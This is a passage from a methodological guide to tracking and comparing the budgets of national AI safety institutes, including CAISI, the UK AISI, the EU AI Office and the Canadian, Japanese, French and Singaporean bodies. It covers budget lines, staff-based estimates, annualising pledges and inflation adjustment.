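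Sources differ on the fiscal 2027 request for CAISI. The House Science Committee and IFP both give $27 million, while NIST's own slides from June show the centre's funding rising from $11 million to $28 million. The higher figure probably counts $0.947 million twice. According to the committee, the White House wants $17 million more for AI at NIST, of which $16.053 million would expand CAISI and $0.947 million is for "adjustments" to existing funding. Adding both parts to CAISI's $10 million gives $27 million. Adding the full $17 million to a base of about $11 million, which already includes the adjustments, gives $28 million. NIST's slides don't explain the calculation, and another method might account for the difference. The discrepancy is small, but a tracker that took one year's figure from each source would show a change in funding that didn't happen.

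A second problem is that $11 million refers to two unrelated sums, which look identical in a search result. In the committee's paper, it is the part of the proposed increase that would pay for evaluating AI systems, alongside $5 million for research and for publishing the results. IFP uses the same figure for the existing base.

NIST has also changed the categories in its request. Earlier requests divided the research account into three broad activities, while the fiscal 2027 request has seven new programmes. CAISI's money is in the one for critical and emerging technologies, which would receive $173 million:

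| Work | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| AI, including CAISI | $56 million | $73 million |
| Quantum science | $90 million | $62 million |
| Biotechnology | $57 million | $38 million |
| Total | $203 million | $173 million |

An analyst who followed only the programme's total would see a $30 million cut in a year when the White House wanted to nearly triple CAISI's funding. NIST publishes a conversion between the old and new categories, which is the right place to start for a series that spans the change.

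Authorisations add another set of numbers. H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill, would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027, which is less than the White House has requested for that year. At the July hearing Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that CAISI needed closer to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources, but neither statement changed the budget.

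| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million, fiscal 2026 | Direction accompanying an appropriation |
| Up to $15 million, fiscal 2026 | The same money plus a loan |
| $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 | Proposed authorisation |
| $27 million or $28 million, fiscal 2027 | President's request |
| $47.7 million, fiscal 2025 | Requested increase for AI across NIST |
| $55 million, fiscal 2026 | Minimum for AI across NIST |
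| About $100 million a year | The bill sponsor's view of the need |

### Fiscal 2027 in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has not settled NIST's budget for the fiscal year that began in October. The agency is running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* says negotiations are still under way. At the fiscal 2026 rate, CAISI would receive about $2 million for the ten weeks up to that date. Continuing resolutions usually prevent agencies from starting new activities, so the expansion in the president's request has to wait.

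Both chambers have draft bills. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* summary lists $1.3 billion for NIST, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summary lists $1.1 billion. Neither summary has a figure for CAISI. If the committees have directed money to the centre, the amount will be in the longer reports that accompany the bills, as the $10 million was in 2026.

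NIST's total budget doesn't help in estimating CAISI's share. The House bill would give NIST about $446 million more than the president requested, an increase of roughly half. According to Gates and Szakal, the bill would restore $175 million for a manufacturing programme that the White House wants to end and add $275 million in earmarks. Research at NIST's laboratories, including CAISI, would get $725.4 million, slightly less than the $729.2 million in the request.

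### Where AISI appears in DSIT's documents

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent its first years as a directorate of DSIT, and its web pages still describe it as one, although the government announced a new host in July 2026. A directorate is a division of a department and does not publish its own accounts. DSIT's statement on who is accountable for public money (DSIT, 2026) lists separate bodies such as the Met Office and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. AISI is not on the list, so responsibility for its spending ran through the department's ordinary management up to its most senior official.

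This leaves three kinds of DSIT document to search: the Estimates that Parliament approves, the annual accounts, and the research plan.

The Estimates use broad budget areas called Estimate lines, and the accounts use the same headings. DSIT's accounts for 2025–26 report total spending of £15,506 million (DSIT, 2026). The lines for the core department include £2,516 million for science and research and £493 million for industrial strategy, but none is named after AISI. If the institute's money was all in the science line, its planned £66 million would have been less than 3% of that line, and a reader could not have separated it from the rest.

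AISI appears in the text of the accounts, where DSIT praises its testing of more than 30 advanced models. The same report mentions the £240 million for the institute. This is planned funding for the four years after 2025–26, but because it appears in the 2025–26 accounts, it is easily mistaken for money DSIT has already spent. The expenditure overview gives no outturn for AISI. The detailed notes might, but they also follow the Estimate lines and may not isolate one directorate. If they don't, the remaining options are a freedom of information request or a written question from a member of Parliament.

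The October 2025 research plan is more useful because it lists AISI in its own row, with £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that. According to a footnote, the planned funding is meant to maintain current operations. The row therefore shows what the government expected the existing institute to cost before ministers promised it a further £120 million in October 2026.

### How far spending can differ from the plan

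DSIT says its spending may not match the research plan because it may carry money into another year when a project is late, move money away from a programme that underspends, or stop funding work that isn't delivering results. Even the 2025–26 column shows planned spending, since the department published it seven months into that year.

There is no AISI outturn to test this against, but DSIT's accounts give one for some of its neighbours in the table:

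| Body | Planned for 2025–26 | Outturn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation | £8,811 million | £9,653 million | 10% more |
| UK Space Agency | £668 million | £756 million | 13% more |
| ARIA | £184 million | £152 million | 17% less |

Part of each difference between the two columns may come from their scope. The plan covers only research and development, while the accounts cover all spending, and the plan's figure for UK Research and Innovation leaves out a few programmes. Still, if AISI's spending differed from its plan by similar proportions, the £66 million could have turned out to be anything from about £55 million to £75 million. This range is only a rough illustration of the uncertainty in a figure that DSIT prints to the nearest million, since a small institute may behave quite differently from a national funding agency.

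The plan also allocates only £55.4 billion of a £58.5 billion research budget, leaving £3.1 billion for programmes that DSIT had not finalised. AISI could receive some of that money without any change to its row in the plan.

### What a research line can leave out

A research and development line may not include all of an institute's costs. British departments have a separate budget for administration, which covers much of the work of running the department. The research plan does not specify which budget pays for AISI's policy and operations staff, and it does not mention offices. The line may also leave out human resources, IT and similar support, because a shared provider, Integrated Corporate Services, supplies corporate services to DSIT as a whole.

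Other footnotes in the same table show that a row can leave out part of a body's funding. The row for the Office for Life Sciences covers only research and excludes the office's spending on manufacturing support. The row for the national academies excludes funding from other DSIT programmes. The footnote for AISI doesn't mention scope, so it is unclear whether the row is complete.

IFP's cost estimates for CAISI suggest how much overheads can matter. For each technical employee, IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 and a full cost of about $350,000, using a multiplier of 1.8 based on NIST's ratio of operating costs to salaries. A budget that covered only salaries would miss over 40% of the cost of employing people. AISI's row must cover more than salaries, because the institute also awards grants and buys services, so the missing share is probably much smaller, and IFP's figure is closer to an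 upper limit than to a usable correction.

The American line has similar gaps. NIST pays for building maintenance from a separate account, and its research account has traditionally had its own category for corporate services. The committees' direction on CAISI mentions research, standards and testing but not overheads. Neither institute has a published breakdown, and adding estimated overheads to only one country's figure would make the comparison worse. It is better to use both lines as published and note that each may exclude some running costs.

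### The end of DSIT and the break in the series

On 22 July 2026, eight days after DSIT published its accounts, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) fact sheet, AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Most of DSIT's science work goes to an enlarged business department, and its digital work to the culture department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined the effects of the split in its September hearing, *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office was already acting as AISI's host by 23 September, when it published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

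AISI began the 2026–27 financial year under DSIT and will end it under the Cabinet Office. The move interrupts the series of departmental accounts that cover AISI, though not necessarily its funding. Someone who checks only DSIT's documents could conclude that AISI's budget had fallen to zero, and someone who adds figures from both departments could count the same money twice. British accounting rules usually require the department that takes over a function to restate the previous year's figures as if it had always been responsible. That keeps the department's totals comparable, but it won't show AISI's spending if the institute is again included in a broader budget line.

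The research plan may also change. It covered DSIT's research budget, most of which now belongs to the business department. If that department updates the plan, it would have no obvious reason to include AISI, which is in the Cabinet Office, so a missing row would not mean that AISI had lost its money.

The next documents to check are the Supplementary Estimates for 2026–27, which normally come out early in the new year and move budgets between departments. A transfer to the Cabinet Office labelled "AI" could cover more than AISI, because responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services is moving there too. The new AI Taskforce, which is to drive the government's overall AI strategy, belongs to another new body, the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so its costs may appear elsewhere, even though Leung is both the taskforce's security adviser and AISI's vice-chair.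 Until a document lists a separate amount for AISI again, the best entry for 2026–27 is the £60 million in the old research plan, with both host departments named and a note that it excludes the £120 million announced in October.

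## Institutes with no budget line of their own

Unlike CAISI and AISI, several institutes have no published budget of their own, so anyone comparing budgets has three options. They can leave the figure blank, which adds no error but drops the institute from every total and ranking. They can use the host body's budget, which is official and can be checked but nearly always overstates what the institute has. Or they can estimate the institute's share of that budget, usually from staff numbers. An estimate comes closest to what readers want to know, but it rests on assumptions that people often leave out when they copy the number.

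The best way to handle a missing budget figure depends on why it is missing. IAPS classes the EU, Canadian, French and Singaporean bodies as similar to AI safety institutes rather than as part of the first wave, and the figure is missing for a different reason in each of the four. Japan's institute, which is part of the first wave, has no visible budget either, so the problem isn't limited to borderline cases.

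### The EU AI Office: the office or the unit

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and does far more than test models. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, supports national authorities and promotes European AI. The Commission lists six units, including those for regulation and compliance, excellence in AI and robotics, and AI safety. Only the AI safety unit does work similar to that of AISI or CAISI. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's responsibilities at well over 100, including imposing fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

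The unit is also much smaller than the office. Shortly before the office gained its full powers in August 2026, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported the reply. Other sources give quite different numbers for what looks like the same body:

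| Staff | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| More than 140 | The whole office, as planned in May 2024 |
| About 85 | The whole office, early 2025 |
| About 30 | Staff working on the AI Act, early 2025 |
| More than 125 | The whole office, at a later date |
| About 60 | "EU AI Office" in a Japanese report of March 2026 |
| More than 140 | The whole office, 2026 |
| Over 40 | The safety unit, 2026 |

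Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have more than 140 people when it began work in June 2024. Virkkunen's reply gives the same figure as the actual number of staff. Someone who compared the two would conclude that the office had not grown in two years, although it had grown from about 85 people.

The two numbers for early 2025 come from an opinion article by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who wanted the office to expand to over 200 people. He compared the 30 people implementing the AI Act with more than 150 at AISI and concluded that the UK had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. If he had counted the whole office, AISI would have had less than twice as many staff. Neither ratio is quite right, because AISI doesn't enforce any law and so doesn't do the kind of work the 30 people were there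 to do.

The 2026 comparison also depends on which EU body is used. According to the Japanese report, AISI has about 200 staff, five times as many as the safety unit but only 1.4 times as many as the whole office. The safety unit is the better match for a core-scope comparison of testing bodies. The whole office is more suitable for estimating how much the EU spends on governing and promoting AI.

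The unit isn't a perfect match for a safety institute. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models as part of enforcement, so some of the unit's testing is also regulatory work. Some comparable work also happens outside the unit. Virkkunen mentioned support from the EU's cybersecurity agency and from a separate cybersecurity unit in the parent directorate. But counting only the unit probably distorts the comparison less than adding about 100 people who mostly do something else.

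The choice will matter more as the office takes on more enforcement. Changes to the AI Act described by the Council of the EU would give the office oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports plans for 53 more posts, for central enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test AI systems. If all 53 were added to the 140, the office would grow by 38% without adding anyone to the safety unit. A tracker that counted the office's staff would then show a large rise in European "AI safety" staff.

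### Working out the unit's share

The usual way to estimate a hidden budget is to assume that money follows people. The compiler divides the institute's staff by the host's staff and multiplies the result by the host's budget. For the EU, the only available host figure is the €46.5 million in setup funding that the Centre for Future Generations listed in 2024:

40 ÷ 140 × €46.5 million = about €13 million

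This is less than a third of the figure in the published tables. It is also a weak estimate.

The most basic flaw in the €13 million estimate is that the €46.5 million it is based on has no stated period, so the estimate can't go in a column of annual budgets. It also combines money and staff figures from different years. Staff figures from 2024 would match the money better. CSIS heard that year that the unit had about 50 people, and the Commission had announced a plan for more than 140 in the whole office. Those numbers give the unit a share of just over a third, or about €17 million. The 50 was probably a plan too, since the unit still had no head that September.

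It is also unclear whether the €46.5 million covers staff. Under its founding decision, the office drew its officials from the parent directorate, and the Commission may have kept paying them from its general administrative budget. In that case, the formula uses salaries paid from another budget to divide up money for contracts and equipment.

Even if the pot includes salaries, the method assumes that each person in the office accounts for the same amount of money. Suppose that €20 million of the total were for outside contracts (an invented figure). With the same staff numbers, the safety unit would have about €28 million if all of those contracts were for testing models (the full €20 million plus its share of the rest), but only about €8 million if they were all for promoting industry.

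Someone compiling these budgets can check the result by estimating staff costs directly, without using the host's budget. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per technical employee, 40 people would cost $14 million a year. This agrees with the earlier result only by coincidence, because the $14 million covers one year and the earlier result covers an unknown period. The $350,000 also reflects American salaries and NIST's overheads. Still, this method produces an annual figure and works even when the host publishes no budget.

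A fair entry for the EU would be "roughly €13 million, estimated; could be half or double; period unknown", with the €46.5 million for the whole office next to it. This shows the order of magnitude but not whether the unit has more money than CAISI.

### Institutes inside an agency or a laboratory

Japan's institute has a secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which also runs cybersecurity programmes and national examinations for IT engineers. According to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), 12 ministries and agencies take part in the institute, along with five related organisations, including IPA. The Cabinet Office leads the council that reviews government policy for the institute, and IPA answers to both the economy ministry and the Digital Agency.

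The institute publishes more about its staff than about its money. In its annual report, Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), it gives a total of about 30 people, including part-timers, and describes itself as a "virtual organization" with many layers of governance. This makes all three options unattractive:

- **A blank** removes one of the oldest institutes from the comparison.
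- **IPA's whole budget** would include examinations, cybersecurity and everything else the agency does.
- **A staff estimate** needs IPA's budget and total staff for the same year, and it needs to know how much of a working week the 30 people provide. Some of them may also be on other organisations' payrolls.

An estimate for the secretariat would also miss work by the partners. Four research bodies, including RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics, have agreed to carry out joint studies with the institute, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology has its own project on standards for managing AI. If the partners pay for this work from their own budgets, the cost belongs in a wide-scope figure, not a core one.

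For now, the best entry is a blank, with the staff number in the next column. A compiler can first search both ministries' budget requests in Japanese, because a sum for the institute could appear there as an item within their funding for IPA. English searches have become less reliable because the host's English name varies, though the initials are the same in every version. The institute's July 2026 presentation uses "Innovation Platform Agency" on some slides and "IT Promotion Agency" on another, and the OECD policy database's entry, *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), still used the old name later that month.

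The government's expansion plans can't stand in for the missing budget figure either. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* covered a draft plan that became a cabinet decision in December 2025, but three months later the institute still had about 30 people. An estimate based on 60 staff would therefore give the cost of the plan rather than the institute's actual spending.

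South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory. Such laboratories have traditionally received much of their income as separate research contracts from ministries. A safety institute might get most of its money from one or two of these contracts, so they are a better guide to its budget than its share of the laboratory's staff.

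### A network with no money of its own: France

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which opened on 31 January 2025, is a shared programme for four existing bodies. LNE (2025) lists them: the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a centre of expertise on digital regulation. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate lead the programme. According to *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (Inria, 2025), an interview with two Inria managers, the government created no new entity and INESIA has no legal personality.

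For INESIA, "the host's budget" could mean any of six budgets, none of them close to the institute's own. The Sénat puts the SGDSN's 2026 budget at about €318 million, which also pays for cybersecurity and for countering foreign interference online. Using that figure as INESIA's budget would make France's institute richer than AISI over four years. Adding up the members' budgets would be even less accurate and would count some money twice, because ANSSI is part of the SGDSN.

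A staff figure exists for only one of the network's four members, LNE. Its head of AI evaluation manages fifteen engineers and researchers with doctorates, according to her speaker profile for a Singapore conference, SCAI's *Agnes Delaborde* (2025). This team is plausibly the core of LNE's contribution to the network, but fifteen is an upper limit, because the laboratory has evaluated AI systems for more than 15 years and presumably has other clients.

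Building a figure from programmes works somewhat better. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) describes a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, which Inria launched in September 2026. The notice doesn't mention INESIA, but Inria's managers had said in 2025 that one of INESIA's tasks was to consolidate a research programme led by Inria, and this one seems to fit. It can go into a wide-scope figure for France, with a note that the notice doesn't mention INESIA. It shouldn't go into a core figure, because the money belongs to Inria and INESIA's remit covers all the systems that the AI Act regulates, including quite simple ones.

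The national budget gives little information about INESIA's funding. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, found no article on AI in the 2027 budget bill and no clear trace of the €655 million that the prime minister had promised in June. The government has also created an AI authority called ARIANE. Once ARIANE has a budget, that figure can be counted as INESIA's only if an official document connects the two bodies.

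The entry for INESIA should therefore read "no separate budget" rather than be left blank, so that readers know a better search is unlikely to find one.

### An old centre with a new title: Singapore

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre received a S$50 million grant, but the grant predates the centre's role as an AI safety institute, so it is not a straightforward measure of the institute's budget.

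Counting the full grant as the institute's budget includes research that the centre finished before it became the institute. A compiler can remove that part by assuming the centre spends the grant evenly over its five years. The grant began on 1 October 2022, so about a third would have been spent when Singapore designated the centre in May 2024, leaving about S$34 million. That is still an upper limit on what the grant provides for AI safety, because it also pays for the centre's other research. A closer estimate would require counting the centre's researchers by topic, and some of them may be university staff whose salaries the grant doesn't cover.

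Singapore's start date can also mislead. The Centre for Future Generations dated the Singaporean body's leadership appointment to 1 June 2022, in a column where the British entry begins in April 2023. A chart of funding by year that used this date could show Singapore funding an AI safety institute before anyone had proposed one. A series for Singapore should begin in May 2024, with the earlier grant in a note and the amount for AI safety marked as unknown.

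### Money that passes through the institute: Canada and AISI

Canada's institute does have a published figure, an initial C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). The figure does not show how little of that money may stay in the institute.

Three organisations share the work of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The federal innovation department leads it, the National Research Council carries out a government-directed research programme, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs another programme for outside researchers (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). CIFAR's programme is worth C$27 million (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). If that money comes out of the institute's C$50 million budget,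 as the announcements suggest, then 54% of the budget is for outside researchers, and C$23 million is left for the department's office and the National Research Council.

Whether to count grants depends on the purpose of the comparison. They belong in an estimate of how much a government spends on AI safety science, but not in an estimate of how many models its institute can test, because a university group studying the theory of AI safety won't test a new model the week before its release. Grants also buy expertise that governments find hard to hire, so leaving them out can make a sensible use of money look like a small budget. A table can show in-house spending and grants to outsiders in separate columns. If there is space for only one figure, it has to include grants for every country or for none.

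*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, which is 9% of the C$27 million. An award can run for several years, so the researchers may have received less than C$2.4 million by the end of 2025.

AISI supports outside research with more than £15 million, but DSIT's research plan has a single row for the institute that doesn't separate grants from running costs. Subtracting £15 million from the £66 million planned for 2025–26 would leave £51 million for running costs. That assumes AISI pays all the grants itself and pays them in that one year, both of which are unlikely. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, also draws on money from other countries. It is safer to give the full £66 million and state that it may include an unknown amount of grants.

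Canada is one of the funders of Britain's Alignment Project, so some money can appear in both countries' figures. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes a Canadian contribution of C$1 million to a "$29-million" initiative. CIFAR's programme used the money to fund four Canadian projects, each with up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*), although BetaKit's headline suggests that it went to Britain. The C$1 million is therefore part of CIFAR's C$27 million, probably part of Canada's C$50 million, and possibly part of the Alignment Project's $29 million. A tracker that lists the Alignment Project as British spending would count the C$1 million for both countries.

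Recording each grant once, under the government that provides the money, avoids double counting. The entries for the country that runs the project and the country where the researchers work mention the grant only in a note.

### Why a missing figure is not a zero

Listing an institute's budget as zero means that it received no money. Japan's institute has about 30 people, so running it costs something. The Centre for Future Generations could not establish the Japanese and French budgets, and correctly listed them as "Unclear".

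Replacing "Unclear" with zero changes every calculation that uses the column. The five annual figures from 2024 worked out earlier, for the UK, the EU, the US, Singapore and Canada, average about $11 million. Adding zeros for Japan and France lowers the average to $8 million and moves the US from slightly below average to clearly above it, although US funding hasn't changed. The zeros also put Japan and France at the bottom of any ranking, and if Japan published a budget next year, a chart would show its funding rising from zero.

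Most spreadsheets leave blank cells and text out of an average but include zeros, so a colleague who replaces the blanks with zeros can change the result without noticing. Sums are riskier because they treat a blank as a zero, so any total should be given with the number of institutes it covers, as in "five of seven institutes".

A missing budget figure should be explained in words rather than left blank. "Not found" means that someone searched for the figure, and the note should list the documents they checked. "No separate budget" means that the institute has no account of its own. A real zero also needs a source, such as a budget table showing that the legislature ended the funding.

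| Institute | Core figure | Note |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI safety unit | Roughly €13 million, estimated | Period unknown; €46.5 million for the whole office |
| Japan's institute | Not found | About 30 staff, including part-timers |
| INESIA | No separate budget | Inria's €13.5 million programme in wide scope only |
| Singapore's institute | Not found | S$50 million grant from 2022 covers the whole centre |
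| Canada's institute | C$23 million in-house, C$27 million in grants | Assumes that the grants come out of the C$50 million |

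## Turning multi-year totals into annual figures

CAISI's $10 million covers a single year, so comparing it with a four-year or five-year total means first converting that total to an annual figure. Dividing the total by the number of years gives the actual budget for each year only if the government spreads the money evenly, and governments often don't.

### The procedure

1. Find the first and last year, preferably in the document that made the promise. "Over five years" can start with the announcement, the next financial year or the signing of a grant.
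2. Look for a yearly profile, which is the amount planned for each year. It often comes out months after the total, in a document that gets little press coverage.
3. Divide evenly only if there is no profile. If the period starts or ends partway through a financial year, count months instead of years.
4. Mark the result as an average, and keep the total and the period next to it.

The research plan that contains AISI's budget shows why a profile is better than an average. DSIT (2025) gives both yearly figures and four-year totals for 2026–27 to 2029–30, so it is possible to check what division would have hidden:

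| Row in the plan (£ million) | Four-year total | Average | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met Office | 1,467 | 367 | 327 | 456 |
| ARIA, a research funding agency | 1,220 | 305 | 220 | 400 |
| Office for Life Sciences | 925 | 231 | 146 | 286 |
| AISI | 240 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The Met Office has a large payment for a supercomputer due in 2027–28. The Office for Life Sciences spends more in the early years because a big health study is still recruiting volunteers. ARIA's budget is growing, so its annual average is 39% higher than its budget for 2026–27. Only AISI has the same budget every year, so its average equals each year's figure. The equal amounts suggest that officials may have set them by dividing £240 million by four.

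### AISI before 2025

AISI's funding began with the initial £100 million that the government announced in April 2023 for its predecessor, later named the Frontier AI Taskforce. That sum had no end date, so it can't be divided by a number of years to get an annual figure.

Spreading the £100 million over 2023–24 and 2024–25, the two financial years before AISI has its own row in DSIT's plans, gives a rough estimate of £50 million a year. CSIS got the same annual figure from unnamed sources in 2024. The match is encouraging, but it would not confirm the estimate if those sources had done the same division.

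The department's own figures for this period are misleading. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum explaining the year's revised budget to Parliament, shows AISI's research spending rising from nothing in 2024–25 to £69.0 million in 2025–26. The stated reason is that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26". But the institute opened in November 2023, and by May 2024 it was running a programme of up to £8.5 million in research grants, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. DSIT also described AISI's money as "continued investment" in its list of allocations for 2025–26.

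The most likely explanation is that DSIT recorded the earlier spending under another heading, possibly the budget line for the digital, broadcasting and media sectors, where the memorandum places some AI spending. A chart of the memorandum's figures would show AISI's funding rising from zero to £69 million in a year, but most of that increase may be a change in bookkeeping.

### From £66 million to £60 million

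DSIT first planned £66 million for AISI in 2025–26 and later raised this to the £69.0 million in the memorandum. It explains only changes of more than 10%, so it gives no reason for the extra £3 million. DSIT also warns that these research figures are background information for a parliamentary committee, not a firm spending commitment.

The government announced the £240 million for the following years in June 2025, as part of the Spending Review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the sum without giving the number of years it covered. The article mentions "the next three years" only in connection with a different sum, £1.2 billion for digital projects across government. A reader who applied the three years to AISI would get £80 million a year, a rise of 21% from £66 million. More than four months later, DSIT published the profile, which showed £60 million a year for four years,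 a fall of 9%. Measured from the revised £69.0 million, the fall is 13%.

So the £240 million headline figure came with a cash cut, which is hard to reconcile with DSIT's explanation that the funding is meant to maintain current operations. The 2025–26 budget may have included one-off costs, such as equipment, or the department may have expected AISI to find savings. The plan doesn't give either reason. In it, DSIT promises that its overall research budget will grow faster than inflation, but not that each row will.

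### What inflation does to a flat budget

A budget that stays at £60 million buys less each year as prices rise. Dividing a future sum by (1 + *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the annual inflation rate and *n* is the number of years ahead, converts it to today's prices. If inflation varies, the divisor is the product of each year's (1 + *r*).

British officials normally adjust for inflation using the GDP deflator, a measure of prices across the whole economy. HM Treasury publishes the deflator with forecasts. The table below uses assumed inflation rates of 2% and 3% to show the size of the effect, but a published analysis should use the latest forecast for each year.

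| Financial year | Cash (£ million) | 2025–26 prices, 2% inflation | 2025–26 prices, 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| 2026–27 | 60 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| 2027–28 | 60 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| 2028–29 | 60 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| 2029–30 | 60 | 55.4 | 53.3 |

By 2029–30, AISI's planned budget would be worth 20% to 23% less than in 2025–26. Work that cost £69 million in 2025–26 would cost £75–78 million by then, but the planned budget is £60 million.

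The choice of starting year matters as much as the inflation rate. If AISI really had £50 million in 2024–25, then £60 million in 2029–30 would be worth £52–54 million in 2024–25 prices, a slight real increase. The same plan could be called a deep cut from the 2025–26 figure of £69.0 million. The evidence for the cut is stronger, because the £69.0 million comes from an official document and the £50 million does not.

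The deflator is also only approximate for a body like AISI, which spends heavily on specialist staff. If AI researchers' salaries rise faster than general prices, the institute's budget loses more purchasing power than the table shows.

Every country's budget in a comparison needs the same correction, based on that country's own inflation rate. CAISI has had about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, but at 2% to 3% inflation, the fiscal 2026 amount was worth 4% to 6% less than the fiscal 2024 amount.

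### The additional £120 million

HM Treasury's press release gives no period for AISI's additional £120 million, although it lists the cost of work on how AI will change jobs as "£10 million per year". Any yearly breakdown of the £120 million would probably be in the Budget document of 28 October, which has chapters on policy decisions and government spending. British Budgets usually show the cost of new measures year by year, but money that comes out of existing budgets may not appear there.

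A year-by-year spending profile, where one is available, should replace any estimate. Without one, the annual figure depends on an assumption about how long the money lasts. The table below shows the annual budget if the new money starts in April 2027, lasts two or three years, and comes on top of the £60 million already planned.

| Financial year | £120 million over two years | £120 million over three years | Basis |
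|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Not found | Not found | Unknown share of the initial £100 million |
| 2024–25 | About £50 million | About £50 million | Unnamed CSIS sources |
| 2025–26 | £69 million | £69 million | Revised plan |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | £60 million | Plan |
| 2027–28 | £120 million | £100 million | Plan plus an average |
| 2028–29 | £120 million | £100 million | Plan plus an average |
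| 2029–30 | £60 million | £100 million | Plan, plus an average in the three-year case |

Either way, the new money more than reverses the cut. AISI's budget for 2027–28 would be 45% above the 2025–26 level if the money is spread over three years and 74% above it if spread over two. The two versions differ most in 2029–30, when the two-year version drops back to £60 million and the institute would have to halve its spending or find new funding. Both versions add up to £360 million over the four years, so that total is safer to quote than any single year's figure, provided all of the £120 million falls within the period.

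The money might also start earlier and rise over time. EconoTimes reported that research on AI's economic effects would get £23 million over three years, which seems to be the work that the Treasury priced at £10 million a year. Three full years at that rate would cost £30 million, but the figures agree if the current year, already more than half over, gets £3 million and the next two get £10 million each. If AISI's money followed the same pattern, it would receive about £16 million extra in 2026–27 and £52 million in each of the next two years. This is a guess based on a neighbouring item, but even a confirmed three-year period would not establish that AISI gets £40 million extra each year.

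The £60 million figure may also have changed. DSIT based its Main Estimate memorandum for 2026–27 on allocations from that year's internal planning, so the memorandum is worth checking for a revised AISI figure. The government has said in the Budget document that there will be another spending review, which could set new amounts for the later years.

### Canada's five years

Canada's C$50 million has a stated period of five financial years, 2024–25 to 2028–29, so it averages C$10 million a year. About C$27 million of it appears to be for outside researchers, which would leave an average of less than C$5 million a year for the government's own work.

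An even split probably overstates spending in the early years. Canada launched its institute in November 2024, more than seven months into the first financial year. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in grants in 2025, less than half of the C$5.4 million that an even split would give, which suggests that most of the money was still to come.

If the institute underspends, its later budgets depend on whether the government lets it keep the unspent money. Suppose it spent only C$4 million (an invented figure) of its C$10 million in the first year. The government could move the other C$6 million into later years, which Canadian budget officials call reprofiling. The total would still be C$50 million, and the remaining four years would average C$11.5 million. If the C$6 million lapsed instead, the total would fall to C$44 million, although the figure in press releases would still be C$50 million.

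An average from the original announcement doesn't show which of these outcomes occurred. The innovation department's yearly results reports and the Public Accounts of Canada would show actual spending, and later budget documents would show any money moved between years. As with AISI, the institute may share a line with other programmes. Until someone finds a figure for the institute's actual spending, the entry should be "C$10 million a year, average of a five-year pledge".

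### Singapore's setup grant

Singapore's S$50 million also covers five years, from the start of the grant in October 2022 to September 2027. It is easy to count from the 2021 announcement by mistake, which would end the funding in 2026.

Because Singapore's financial year starts in April, the grant spans six financial years instead of five. Dividing it by month gives S$5 million for FY2022, S$10 million for each of the next four years, and S$5 million for FY2027. Entering S$10 million for all six years would overstate the grant by S$10 million.

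Even the correct division treats setup money as a running cost. A new centre has to buy equipment, fit out laboratories and hire its first researchers, and it doesn't repeat most of those purchases every year. If the Digital Trust Centre had spent half the grant in its first two years, it would have spent S$12.5 million a year in that period and about S$8.3 million a year afterwards. It would have had about S$29 million left when it became Singapore's AI safety institute in May 2024, compared with S$34 million under an even split. If it had started slowly, as new organisations often do, it would have had more than S$34 million left.

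A setup grant is a poor match for CAISI's annual appropriation, which pays for a body that already exists. The comparison is fairer if the Singaporean figure is labeled "setup grant, average" and left out of growth calculations.

### Adding pledges that overlap

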